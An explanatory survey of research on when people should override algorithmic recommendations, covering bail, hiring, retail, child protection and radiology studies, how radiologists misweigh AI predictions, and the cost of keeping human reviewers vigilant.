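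The main measure of success was how long people stayed in the job. Turnover was expensive because workers received several weeks of paid training, and half of those whose jobs had ended had stayed no more than 99 days. Introducing the test lengthened stays by about 25%.

The researchers counted an override for every pair of applicants in which the manager hired one and turned down the other, who had a better colour. They then divided the total by the highest number possible for that group of applicants. Suppose three greens and two yellows apply for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each. The yellow was hired ahead of two greens, which makes two overrides. Hiring both yellows ahead of all three greens would have made six, so the override rate is 33%. The average rate in the data was 22%.

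Managers whose override rate was one standard deviation higher, or roughly 10 percentage points, hired people who stayed 6% to 7% less time. This held when Hoffman and colleagues compared managers at the same location with similar applicants. If managers had overridden the test only when they knew something useful, those who did so more often should have hired better people. The test also lengthened stays less at locations with more overrides, by about 9% where the override rate was one standard deviation above average, compared with about 26% at an average location.

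Some applicants whom a manager first passed over were hired at the same workplace in a later month, so some of the missing outcomes can be observed. Compared with the reds hired ahead of them, greens stayed about 14% longer and yellows about 12% longer. Greens also stayed 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, but that estimate was imprecise. Managers do not seem to have been giving up longer stays to get faster work, since hourly output was no better where they overrode the test more.

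The study was not an experiment, and its data did not include job offers. If every green applicant turned down an offer and the manager then hired a yellow one, the hire would look like an override. This is less likely in groups with at least as many green applicants as vacancies, and the main result held in those groups. The researchers also warn that a manager's impressions may be worth more in jobs with complex tasks or teamwork.

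### Stock and prices in retail

Retailers can let a system decide for some products and a person for others, an experiment that courts usually can't run. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports such a test at a car parts retailer, where letting merchants override the data-driven tool reduced profitability by 5.77%. Overrides raised profitability for products in the growth stage of their life cycle but lowered it for mature and declining ones. Merchants plausibly did better with growth-stage products because new parts have little sales history, so a merchant may know things about demand that the data do not yet show.

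A later experiment had the opposite overall result. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, found that merchants at a spare parts chain raised profitability by 4.92% compared with automation alone. According to the web appendix, the data covered 24 merchants and 17,476 products, of which only 521 were in the growth stage. Unless these 521 earned far more than the rest, merchants must have helped with established products too.

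In the later experiment, merchants changed the demand forecast that went into the inventory algorithm. They could add what they knew, such as that a garage chain was about to open nearby, while the algorithm calculated how much to stock. That may be why it worked, though other differences between the two experiments could also explain the reversal. Kesavan and colleagues also found that better forecasts do not necessarily mean higher profits, so a firm that judges its merchants by forecast accuracy could ban profitable overrides.

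People sometimes override a system because their goal differs from the one it was designed for. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, a 2010 study of five supermarkets, describes managers who consistently changed automated orders, and suggests that their incentives may differ from the system's aim of minimising cost. For example, a manager who has to find staff to fill the shelves may want a delivery on a quiet day. If the system leaves out this labour cost, its figures will overstate the loss from overriding it.

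In a 2008 pilot at the fashion retailer Zara, a system that recommended clearance prices raised revenue by almost 6%, but when Zara introduced it widely in 2010, managers too often ignored it. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) used data from seven clearance campaigns to find out why, and found that old habits were a large part of the reason. They did not estimate what each deviation cost, so the 6% indicates how much revenue was at stake, not how much was lost to overrides.

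Managers kept setting prices by watching how fast stock was running out, as they had before the system arrived. In countries where Zara owned the shops, each extra week needed to sell the stock was associated with a 2.3% higher probability of deviating from the recommended price, and with deviations that were 10.8% larger. Each additional price to set was also associated with a 6.8% higher probability of deviating. Franchise managers, if anything, followed the system more when they had more prices to set.

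Zara then showed managers the expected revenue, which had no significant effect on how often they followed the system. When it also added a reference point for judging whether the figure was good, the share of recommendations that franchise managers followed rose by 9.5 percentage points from 46.4%. The change also helped increase revenue.

### When people override well

Private information did not by itself make the bail judges good at overriding the algorithm, though it is the usual argument for letting people override. All the judges received reports with facts that the algorithm left out, such as details of the charges or signs of mental illness. The best judges overrode about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The two groups also had similar political affiliations and years of experience, although the best judges were much less likely to have worked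 in law enforcement.

The two groups used the extra facts differently. In a survey, the more accurate judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and a defendant's finances, while the less accurate judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to the risk factors that court officers had flagged. The more accurate judges more often ordered treatment or counselling instead of monetary bail.

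A limit on the number of overrides would thus restrict good and bad judges alike. A court could try to identify the good ones from their results, but Angelova and colleagues caution that most of their estimates for individual judges are too imprecise for this, even with at least 100 cases per judge.

A trial in child protection gives the strongest evidence that an organisation can arrange for its staff to have useful information that an algorithm lacks. In a trial covering 4,681 children, Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, randomised whether teams of US social workers could see an algorithm's risk score when deciding which reported families to investigate. The score came from a fairly simple statistical model, ran from 1 to 20 and summarised a family's history with the authorities. The agency deliberately kept the current allegation out of the model, so the workers always had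 information that the score did not reflect.

When the score was available, hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21%. Workers did not carry out more investigations, either overall or of children with high scores. They chose differently among children with similar scores, and mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes in the family more often in their notes. Nearly all of the benefit came from complicated cases, such as those in which workers expressed uncertainty in their notes.

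The law ruled out a group in which the algorithm decided alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if it had picked the 30% of children with the highest scores for investigation. They assumed that skipping the visit would have done no harm to children whom workers had investigated but the algorithm would not have picked, which favors the algorithm. Even so, children did slightly better under workers who had the score, though the difference was not statistically significant under realistic assumptions about how much an investigation helps. It is safer to conclude that giving workers the final say did not make children less safe here than that it improved on full automation.

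Forcing the teams to follow the highest scores would probably not have helped much either. Among children who scored 20 and whom workers did not investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when workers could not see the score, but only 0.1 above when they could. Workers who saw the score were mostly right about which of these families not to investigate. They also decided in teams of about five, which may have helped but takes more staff time than having one person decide.

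### Algorithm aversion

Most people in these studies overrode the system too often, possibly because they had seen it fail. Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it performs better than a person. In experiments published in 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people became less willing to use a statistical model after watching it make forecasts and seeing its mistakes, even if it had forecast better than a human.

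Almost everyone who works with a model will see it make mistakes. If a model is right 90% of the time, an officer who learns the outcome of 20 cases has an 88% chance of seeing at least one error. If she then goes back to her own judgement because the model is imperfect, without considering that she is right only 80% of the time, she makes ten more errors per hundred cases.

People seem to be less averse to an algorithm if they can make small changes to its output, according to a later finding by Dietvorst and colleagues that Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite. Allowing small changes could do little harm. If a bank refuses loans above a predicted default risk of 15% and lets officers adjust the prediction by up to two percentage points, an officer can approve an applicant rated at 16% but not one rated at 30%. This confines her overrides to close calls, where mistakes cost the least on average.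 But she also can't make a larger change when she has decisive private information, such as proof that the file belongs to someone else.

Aversion to algorithms is not universal. In some experiments in the same literature, people preferred an algorithm's advice to a person's, sometimes even when the advice was wrong. Aversion is also hard to isolate in the field. After hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, the less accurate bail judges became much more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants, with no detectable effect on misconduct rates. This resembles aversion, but the judges were reacting to a bad outcome, whether or not the algorithm had caused it.

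### Recommendations as reference points

People can also override recommendations too rarely, because a mistake feels worse when they have gone against advice. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model this mathematically in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. In their model, the recommendation acts as a reference point, and a person who departs from it and turns out to be wrong suffers an extra penalty. This may be a reprimand, an audit, or just a stronger feeling of loss when they compare the result with what would have happened had they followed the recommendation.

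For a loan officer, let *a* be the cost of refusing a good applicant and *b* the cost of lending to someone who defaults. Losses are lowest if she lends whenever the probability of default is at most

a ÷ (a + b)

With costs of €1,000 and €4,000, the limit is 20%. Now let *d* be the extra cost to her if she lends against a recommendation to refuse and the applicant defaults. She will lend only if the probability is at most

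a ÷ (a + b + d)

If *d* is also €4,000, her limit falls to 11%. She might put an applicant's risk at 15% after considering the recommendation and her own information. Lending would then cost the bank 15% × €4,000 = €600 on average, and refusing would cost 85% × €1,000 = €850, so the bank would want her to lend. But to her, lending feels like a cost of 15% × €8,000 = €1,200, so she refuses, and the bank gets no benefit from her private information, however good it is.

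A recommendation to lend can lead a loan officer to approve riskier loans. If wrongly refusing a loan against that advice costs her an extra €1,000, she will accept risks of up to 33%.

Evidence from bail courts is consistent with the idea that recommendations affect decisions beyond the information they provide. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases, probably because judges expected less blame if a release went wrong. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that the algorithm's predictions had stayed the same, so new information about risk cannot explain the change.

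Elections seem to have a similar effect. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before a vote, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, then went back to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct rates hardly changed. A low override rate may therefore reflect only fear of blame.

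McLaughlin and Spiess suggest changing when the system gives advice. If officers are afraid to overrule a refusal, the system should recommend refusal less often, and when it is unsure it could answer "don't know" or give no recommendation. In those cases the officer loses some information, but she can use her own without risking the extra blame for overruling the system.

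## Why people combine their judgement with an AI's badly

People use recommendations badly even when nobody's treatment, job or freedom depends on the answer, so fear of blame cannot be the only reason. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had radiologists read old chest X-rays, some with an AI's predictions and some without (*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, working paper 2023, revised August 2026). The AI outperformed most of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not make them more accurate on average. The researchers traced this to two errors in how people weigh evidence.

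### The experiment with 227 radiologists

The researchers recruited 227 professional radiologists, mostly through companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals. The X-rays came from 324 former patients of Stanford University's health system. Radiologists always saw the X-ray, and depending on the experimental condition they also saw the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. For each patient, they estimated the probability of various abnormalities and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

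The AI was CheXpert, a neural network from 2019 trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays. It used only the image and gave a probability for each abnormality. The clinical history gave radiologists information that the AI did not have, namely the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The radiologists knew the AI lacked this information, and they had looked at 50 sample predictions before they began.

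Most participants (159) assessed each patient only once. Another 33, from a hospital group in Vietnam, assessed the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones. The remaining 35 assessed 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. For the 68 radiologists in the last two groups, the researchers could compare the same person's opinion of the same X-ray with and without the AI.

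Five experienced chest specialists from Mount Sinai assessed every patient from the X-ray and the history. An abnormality counted as present if the average of their probability estimates was above 50%, so "accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with the specialists. The experiment could not take the right answers from hospital records because many chest conditions have no definitive test, and doctors mostly test patients they already suspect of being ill, which is the selective labels problem again.

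### A better AI, but no better radiologists

The study compares the AI with the radiologists by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with a disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. (AUC stands for "area under the curve", after a graph of correct detections against false alarms.) Suppose two ill patients get scores of 70% and 30%, and three healthy ones get 40%, 20% and 5%. There are six ways to pair an ill patient with a healthy one, and the ill patient scores higher in five, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Only the ranking matters, so halving every score would leave the AUC unchanged.

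The main results cover two broad abnormalities: airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung) and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest. The AI had an AUC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined a radiologist's unaided estimate with the AI's prediction reached 0.88, so the radiologists' estimates contained useful information that the AI's predictions lacked.

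Radiologists who saw the predictions achieved none of this gain on average. With the X-ray alone, their probabilities were 22.6 percentage points away from the specialists' verdict. Adding the AI increased this gap by 0.3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, while adding the clinical history reduced it by 0.9 points, or 4%. The radiologists' estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's predictions, so they had not simply ignored it.

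The gains and losses from AI assistance cancelled out. Assistance helped when the AI predicted with high confidence that an abnormality was absent, but hurt when its prediction was uncertain. It also helped radiologists who had been unsure, and hurt those who had been confident that nothing was wrong. An extra prediction could not make someone who weighed evidence perfectly do worse on average, because she could always ignore it.

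### Two errors in weighing evidence

Evidence is easier to add up in log-odds than in percentages. The odds of a disease are the probability that it is present divided by the probability that it is absent, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% have log-odds of −2.2, 0 and +2.2. Evidence of +1 adds 1 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and evidence of −1 divides them by the same amount.

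Agarwal and colleagues described the radiologists' beliefs with this formula:

reported log-odds = b × AI evidence + d × own log-odds

The radiologist's own log-odds come from her estimate without the AI. If she weighed evidence perfectly, b and d would both equal 1, and she would count as AI evidence only what the prediction adds to what she already knows.

Radiologists gave their own opinion nearly its full weight (estimated d = 0.88), but gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of its full weight (estimated b = 0.26). This is automation neglect, giving the AI's evidence too little weight relative to one's own (b smaller than d). The opposite, b larger than d, is automation bias.

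The other error is signal dependence neglect, which means treating the AI's prediction as independent evidence although it partly rests on information the person has already used. Here the radiologist and the AI both saw the same X-ray. A model in which radiologists ignored this overlap fitted their answers far better than two models in which they allowed for it. For instance, when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their estimates on average. If they had allowed for the overlap, they would have lowered them, even if they gave the AI too little weight.

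Radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent. This rules out another possibility the researchers considered, that radiologists revise their estimates only upwards, perhaps because they fear being sued for missing something.

### Counting the same shadow twice

In an invented example, 15% of patients have a lung opacity, and the AI estimates from an X-ray that one patient has a 32% probability of having one. Taken alone, the AI's estimate is evidence of about +1. The radiologist has noticed a faint shadow on the same X-ray and put the probability at 10%.

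The AI's 32% partly reflects that shadow, so she needs to know how often an X-ray that she would rate at 10% shows an opacity when the AI gives it about 32%. Of 1,000 X-rays that she would rate at 10%, 100 show an opacity and 900 do not. The AI usually gives a higher score when a faint shadow is a real opacity, so it might give about 32% to 20 of the 100 and 297 of the 900. Only 20 of these 317 patients have an opacity, which is 6% rather than 10%. Once she allows for the shared image, the prediction is therefore mild evidence against disease, worth −0.5.

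| How she combines the two | Calculation | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Allows for the shared image | −2.2 − 0.5 = −2.7 | 6% |
| Uses the estimated weights and ignores the overlap | 0.26 × 1 + 0.88 × (−2.2) = −1.7 | 16% |
| Gives both full weight and ignores the overlap | 1 − 2.2 = −1.2 | 23% |

A radiologist with the estimated weights moves from 10% up to 16%, when she should have moved down to 6%. Persuading her to trust the AI more would increase her error, because she would count the shadow a second time at full weight.

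Recent theoretical work similarly separates the two errors. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes neglect of the overlap as double-counting and shows that it does no harm if the person and the AI have no information in common. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) models awareness of the overlap as a belief about the evidence, and distrust of the AI as a separate discount on its signal. A training course could therefore correct one error without affecting the other.

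### Why too little weight is harmless and overlap is not

Automation neglect wastes useful evidence, but it cannot by itself make decisions worse if people weight their own information correctly (d = 1). The radiologists' recommendations implied that they considered a false alarm about half as bad as a missed abnormality. By the formula used for the loan officer, they should therefore recommend follow-up when the probability of an abnormality is above one third.

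Suppose a radiologist estimates a probability of 20% and the AI provides new evidence of +1, after allowing for any overlap. The correct estimate is then 40%, which calls for follow-up. If she gives the evidence only 26% of its proper weight, she reaches 24% and doesn't follow up, just as she wouldn't have without the AI. New evidence of +3 would take her to 35% and change her decision. That change would be right, because the correct estimate would be 83%. Since she moves in the right direction but not far enough, any evidence that changes her decision at reduced weight would also change it at full weight.

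This guarantee fails if she ignores the overlap, because she may then move in the wrong direction. Take a radiologist who starts at 30%, with evidence that looks like +1 but is really −0.5. Even with d = 1 and the AI's evidence at 26% of its weight, she rises to 36% and orders a follow-up. The correct estimate is 21%, and without the AI she would have left the patient alone. (The guarantee also fails, though usually by less, if she gives her own opinion slightly too little weight, as the estimate of 0.88 suggests.)

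Agarwal and colleagues tested this by sorting the radiologists' readings by how the AI's evidence looked alone and after allowing for the overlap. The last two columns show how much AI assistance changed the readings' distance from the specialists' verdict, in percentage points. Negative numbers mean an improvement.

| AI evidence taken alone, compared with its true value | Share of readings | Actual change | Change with perfect weighing |
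|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction, no stronger | 25% | −9.5 | −20.8 |
| Same direction, but stronger | 52% | +3.2 | −1.0 |
| Opposite direction | 23% | +4.2 | −8.5 |

The losses in the lower two rows almost exactly cancel the gain in the first, so the average effect was close to zero. If people had weighed their own judgement against the AI's perfectly, every row would show an improvement.

The log-odds formula may still be a poor description of how people think. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) had 377 people judge whether people in photographs were over 21, before and after an AI told them which answer was more likely. Participants who were already fairly sure barely changed their estimates when the AI agreed with them, but changed them a lot when it disagreed. The log-odds formula implies that very confident people should change their estimates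 least in either case, and two other models fitted the data better. However, these participants saw only a verdict, whereas the radiologists saw a probability, and a more flexible formula made little difference to the radiology results. It seems safest to treat b and d as summaries of behaviour.

### Giving each case to the AI or to a radiologist

If radiologists combine the two sources badly, a hospital might do better by keeping them apart. Agarwal and colleagues calculated what would happen if the AI's prediction determined who decided each case: the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the prediction. They set the cost of a radiologist's time at $10 per patient, with or without the AI, since assistance hardly changed the time she needed. The best choice minimises

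cost of a missed abnormality × decision loss + cost of the radiologist's time

In decision loss, a false alarm counts half as much as a missed abnormality. Nobody knows what value to put on avoiding a missed abnormality, so the researchers repeated the calculation for many values. The results form a "loss-time frontier", a curve of the lowest decision loss achievable for each amount of radiologists' time.

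For airspace opacity, a radiologist working alone took 2.8 minutes per patient and had a decision loss equal to 12.4 missed abnormalities per 100 cases. At the point on the frontier with the lowest loss, radiologists are involved in 51% of cases and the AI decides the other 49% alone. Moving to that point would reduce errors and save $4.90 of radiologists' time per case (49% × $10). If a missed abnormality costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case.

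Radiologists should decide most of the cases sent to them without seeing the AI's prediction. Seeing it helped them when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, but in those cases the AI alone was more accurate than a radiologist with its help. If radiologists weighed evidence perfectly, and each missed abnormality cost $10,000, the AI would decide only 21% of cases alone and radiologists would decide the rest with its help.

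Pranav Rajpurkar, who co-wrote the study, has since argued for separate roles more generally. The radiologists' society RSNA, which published an editorial by him and the physician Eric Topol, reports that he considers the profession "stuck between distrust and dependence" (RSNA, 2025).

The saving of $4.9 is probably too high for an ordinary hospital. The calculation covers one abnormality at a time, but a radiologist usually has to check an X-ray for several. If she must look at the image anyway to rule out a broken rib, letting the AI decide about the lungs saves only part of her time. Radiologists might also read differently once they know that the AI has removed the easy cases. However, the frontier is based on the radiologists' actual decisions, so it does not depend on whether the log-odds formula is right.

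### People who follow a wrong AI

Other experiments seem to show that people trust AI too much. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI, but that the researchers had made up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% and 46% correctly.

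People can interpret an image correctly and still let an AI's wrong estimate change what they do about it. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation, trainee doctors assessed breast images alongside a language model's risk estimates. When the estimate was wrong, they often still classified the image correctly, but in 19.4% of those cases they changed the patient's management to follow the estimate.

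People can over-rely on an AI and still benefit from it on average. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 radiography study, participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points after correct AI feedback and fell by 4.8 points after incorrect feedback. If those effects held, the feedback would improve accuracy overall as long as the AI was right in more than about 26% of cases. Students lost 9.6 points after incorrect feedback and would need an AI that was right in more than 42% of cases.

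These results conflict less with automation neglect than they appear to. Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong, but a radiologist has to decide before she knows whether it is wrong. Suppose she puts the probability of disease at 30% and the AI provides new evidence worth +4 in log odds. Even if she gives this evidence only 26% of its proper weight, her estimate rises to 55%. If the patient turns out to be healthy, this counts as over-reliance, although she gave the AI too little weight. Someone who weighed the evidence perfectly would have reached 96% and made the same mistake.

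The share of wrong suggestions that people follow therefore cannot by itself show whether they trust an AI too much. Dratsch's inexperienced readers also got a fifth of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was right, and they would have scored higher by copying every suggestion. They relied on the AI in the wrong cases, which is a different problem from relying on it too much. Kovach and colleagues found that contradiction moves people more than agreement, which is consistent with this, since an AI that contradicts a correct and confident reader can do a lot of harm.

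### When people overrate their own information

People can also underuse an AI because they overrate their own knowledge. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found that this was the main problem in a fact-checking experiment with amateurs. The same formula gave weights of 0.8 for the AI and 1.6 for people's own information, compared with 0.26 and 0.88 among the radiologists. Both groups gave the AI too little weight relative to themselves, but for opposite reasons. Correcting the amateurs' overconfidence would have raised their accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their neglect of the AI would have raised it by only 0.1 points.

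The researchers suggest that professionals understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to it. The tasks also differed in how much information people had in common with the AI. The fact-checkers' judgements were only weakly correlated with the AI's, so ignoring the overlap could do little harm. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give professionals and amateurs the same cases and vary how much of the AI's information they also have. They would also have to record everyone's opinion before showing them the advice, which studies of over-reliance often don't do.

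Radiologists who know their own limits seem to gain more from AI. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data from the same 227 radiologists, covering 15 abnormalities and converting their probabilities into yes-or-no diagnoses. Accuracy was 90.09% without the AI and 90.61% with it. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose average confidence was closer to their actual accuracy gained more from the AI, as did the less accurate among those who were equally well calibrated. These are only associations, and neither was significant in a subsample of 140 radiologists.

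### Limits of the radiology experiment

CheXpert is an old image classifier, and a more accurate AI would probably take over more cases. But it might not solve the problem of overlap, because a better model reading the same X-ray may agree with the radiologist even more often. The experiment also provides little evidence about systems that a radiologist can question in conversation.

Some results depend on treating the specialists' verdict, which is an opinion, as the correct answer. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced it with the consensus of the participants themselves, the AI beat only 43% to 48% of them instead of 78%. The benefit of clinical history is also uncertain. The specialists had read the history too, so a radiologist who sees the same notes may agree with them more even where the notes mislead. With a standard based on participants who had seen only the X-ray, the benefit disappeared.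 But that standard penalises radiologists for learning something from the notes, so the experiment cannot show how much the history is worth.

The evidence for automation neglect is also weaker than the evidence that radiologists ignore the overlap. The weights of 0.26 and 0.88 take the radiologists' stated probabilities at face value. After the researchers corrected for each radiologist's tendency to state probabilities that were too high or too low, the weights were 0.60 and 0.64, so radiologists weighted the AI's evidence and their own almost equally. The model in which radiologists ignore the overlap still fitted best.

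Participants never learned whether they had been right, so they had no chance to discover when to trust the AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) reports that hospital radiologists at first rejected 30% of an AI's positive findings of blood clots in the lung, but only 12% by the second year. They agreed with the AI more often, but had not necessarily become more skilled at using it. Feedback does not always solve the problem either. The amateur fact-checkers saw the right answer after every claim and still overrated their own information. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), 240 participants changed their beliefs about an AI's accuracy too little in response to what they saw.

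Changing the AI may be easier than changing the people. Alex Moehring, a co-author of the radiology study, suggested in an interview with MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy that AI could be trained to concentrate on information that people are not already using. People would then be right to treat its predictions as independent evidence. The child protection agency that kept the current allegation out of its risk model had done something similar, and its social workers used the score well. Such an AI may be less accurate alone than one that uses all the information, so it makes sense only if a person will make the final decision.

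## The time and attention that review takes

Even a radiologist who weighed an AI's predictions perfectly would have to spend time and attention on them. The verification cost of a recommendation is the time and mental effort a person needs to check whether it is right. Time is the easiest part to measure, in minutes per case. Mental effort is how hard the person thinks during those minutes. A loan officer who spends five minutes comparing bank statements puts in more mental effort than one who spends five minutes scrolling through the file, but the bank pays both the same for that time.

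Vigilance is the attention it takes to catch rare errors. A loan officer can't know in advance which files contain errors, so she has to stay alert through all of them. If her attention lapses, her timesheet won't show it, but the bank will catch fewer errors and may not find out until the loans default.

### How accurate advice can increase effort

*Human and Machine* (Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, 2024) shows that accurate advice from a machine can increase the mental effort people put into a decision. In its rational-inattention model, attention takes effort, and people give a decision only as much attention as it is worth. The machine's reports are always accurate and take no effort to read, but they are sometimes incomplete.

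In a model of this kind, the person starts with a belief, such as a 10% chance that a loan application is fraudulent. Reading the file makes her more certain one way or the other, and the more uncertainty she removes, the more effort it costs. She stops when further certainty would cost more than it is worth. If the decision is yes or no and both kinds of error are equally bad, the standard version of the model gives a simple stopping point:

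log-odds of being right = value of a right decision ÷ price of a unit of attention

An officer with a ratio of 1.4 stops reading the file when she is 80% sure, and one with a ratio of 4.6 stops when she is 99% sure. An officer who is already at her threshold at the start doesn't read the file at all.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 applications are fraudulent. In all of these, the stated income doesn't match the tax records. The same is true of 100 honest applications, perhaps because the applicant has just changed jobs. A machine flags every mismatch but can't determine the reason for it, so only half of the 200 flagged applications are fraudulent. The table compares an officer in a hurry with one who has plenty of time. It gives their effort in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a coin toss.

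| Per 1,000 applications | Files read | Effort (bits) | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried officer (80% sure), no machine | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Hurried officer, with machine | 200 | 56 | 40 |
| Unhurried officer (99% sure), no machine | 1,000 | 388 | 10 |
| Unhurried officer, with machine | 200 | 184 | 2 |

Without the machine, the hurried officer is 90% sure that each application is honest, so she approves them all unread. When the machine flags an application, the chance of fraud rises to 50%, which makes it worth reading. The machine therefore adds to her work, but it more than halves her errors. Of the 40 errors she makes with the machine, 20 are refusals of honest applicants, a mistake she never made before. The unhurried officer would have read every application anyway, so the machine halves her effort.

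These invented figures reproduce the paper's main results. Machine input always raises overall accuracy, but it can increase certain kinds of error and the effort people spend. Effort rises when people would have been sure enough to decide without examining the case, but the machine input gives them a reason to doubt. This is most likely when they are short of time. ESMT Berlin, a business school that publicised the research, warns that a machine meant to improve a decision can also slow it down.

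The guarantee about accuracy holds only if the machine's reports are always correct and the person interprets them correctly. Neither condition was met in the case of the radiologists who counted the same shadow twice.

### Alerts and reading times in a hospital system

Evidence is mixed on whether AI assistance reduces the time spent on each case. Goldsmith-Pinkham and two co-authors cite a 2024 meta-analysis in which it reduced the time to read medical images by 27%, but the 227 radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment took about 4% longer when they had the AI's predictions.

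Their own study, from January 2026, covers everyday practice. It includes 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lung, signed by 389 radiologists before and after a US hospital system introduced an AI at eight sites. The AI was a neural network trained on more than 15,000 scans. It gave a yes-or-no answer, and if it found a clot, it showed an orange alert and moved the scan to the top of the queue.

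Radiologists agreed with the AI in 97% of cases where it found no clot and in 84% of cases where it found one. Since most scans show no clot, they disagreed in about 33 of every 1,000 cases. The share of alerts they rejected fell from 30% in the first year to 12% in the second, but rates varied widely between radiologists. By the fifth year the median radiologist rejected no alerts, while those most inclined to disagree rejected about half.

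A radiologist's rejection rate is a poor measure of how closely she looks at the alerts. The researchers recorded how often radiologists moved the cursor over the image that had triggered the alert. Those who did this least often (for 8% of alerts) and most often (45%) both rejected about 19% of alerts, while those in between (26%) rejected only 9%. The researchers suggest that some people reject alerts because they ignore the AI and others because they examine its evidence closely.

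The average time from ordering a scan to the diagnosis rose by about nine minutes, from 3.57 to 3.72 hours. This includes waiting, so it is a poor measure of how long radiologists spent reading. For patients with a clot, the average rose by 23 minutes, even though the AI was supposed to move them up the queue. For a typical radiologist, more than 99% of alerts arrived after the radiologist had opened the scan, so reordering the queue could do little to speed up diagnosis.

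Meanwhile, the average number of these scans per radiologist rose from 5.3 to 10.4 a month, and patients' death rates hardly changed. The researchers see a possible gain in productivity but also mention changes in staffing and a general rise in scanning. Ten scans a month can only be a small part of a radiologist's work, so the increase doesn't show that radiologists got more done overall.

The three largest sites started using the AI in August and September 2019, and the other five between July 2020 and July 2022. A staggered rollout can help separate the AI's effects from those of other changes, such as the pandemic. Suppose diagnosis times rise by ten minutes at a site with the AI and, over the same months, by eight minutes at a site still waiting for it. The AI then accounts for about two minutes of the increase, if the two sites would otherwise have changed in the same way. The comparison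 would be misleading if, for example, the first site also lost several radiologists that year. After July 2022, every site had the AI, so this comparison was no longer possible.

The paper doesn't make this comparison yet. It reports averages before and after the rollout, and the researchers plan to estimate causes later. Even then, the fall in rejections will be hard to explain, because the sites still waiting for the AI have no alerts to reject and so offer no comparison. Radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking. To find out, researchers would have to know which alerts were correct. Second scans within 30 days give only a hint, because few patients had one and a clot can form or dissolve between scans. Where a radiologist had rejected an alert and the patient was scanned again, both the radiologist and the AI found a clot on the second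 scan in 31% of cases.

### Paying for vigilance

Careful checking costs more per error caught as the AI improves. Suppose a loan officer catches every mistake if she spends €3 worth of time and effort checking each recommendation.

| For 1,000 cases | AI wrong in 10% | AI wrong in 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 100 | 1 |
| Cost of checking | €3,000 | €3,000 |
| Cost per error caught | €30 | €3,000 |

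If each error costs the bank €500, checking the weaker AI takes €3 of work per case and saves €50 in errors, so the oversight cost is −€47. Checking the better AI takes the same work but saves only €0.50 per case, so the oversight cost is €2.50. The bank loses money by having the better AI checked, even though the officer catches every error.

The example so far has assumed that the bank knows the officer checks the AI's recommendations. Usually a bank can't see this, and an officer who accepts every recommendation will look almost as good as a careful one. Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon examined this problem in *The human-AI contracting paradox* (2025). According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, they find that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable.

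An officer who receives a bonus for every correct decision has reason to check the AI only if checking raises her expected bonus by at least €3, the value of her effort. If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, checking raises her chance of the bonus from 90% to 100%, so the bonus must be at least €30. If the AI is wrong in 0.1% of cases, checking raises her chance from 99.9% to 100%, so the bonus must be at least €3,000. Because the bank would owe the bonus on all 1,000 cases, it would pay €3 million to catch one error, compared with €30,000 to catch a hundred errors by the weaker AI.

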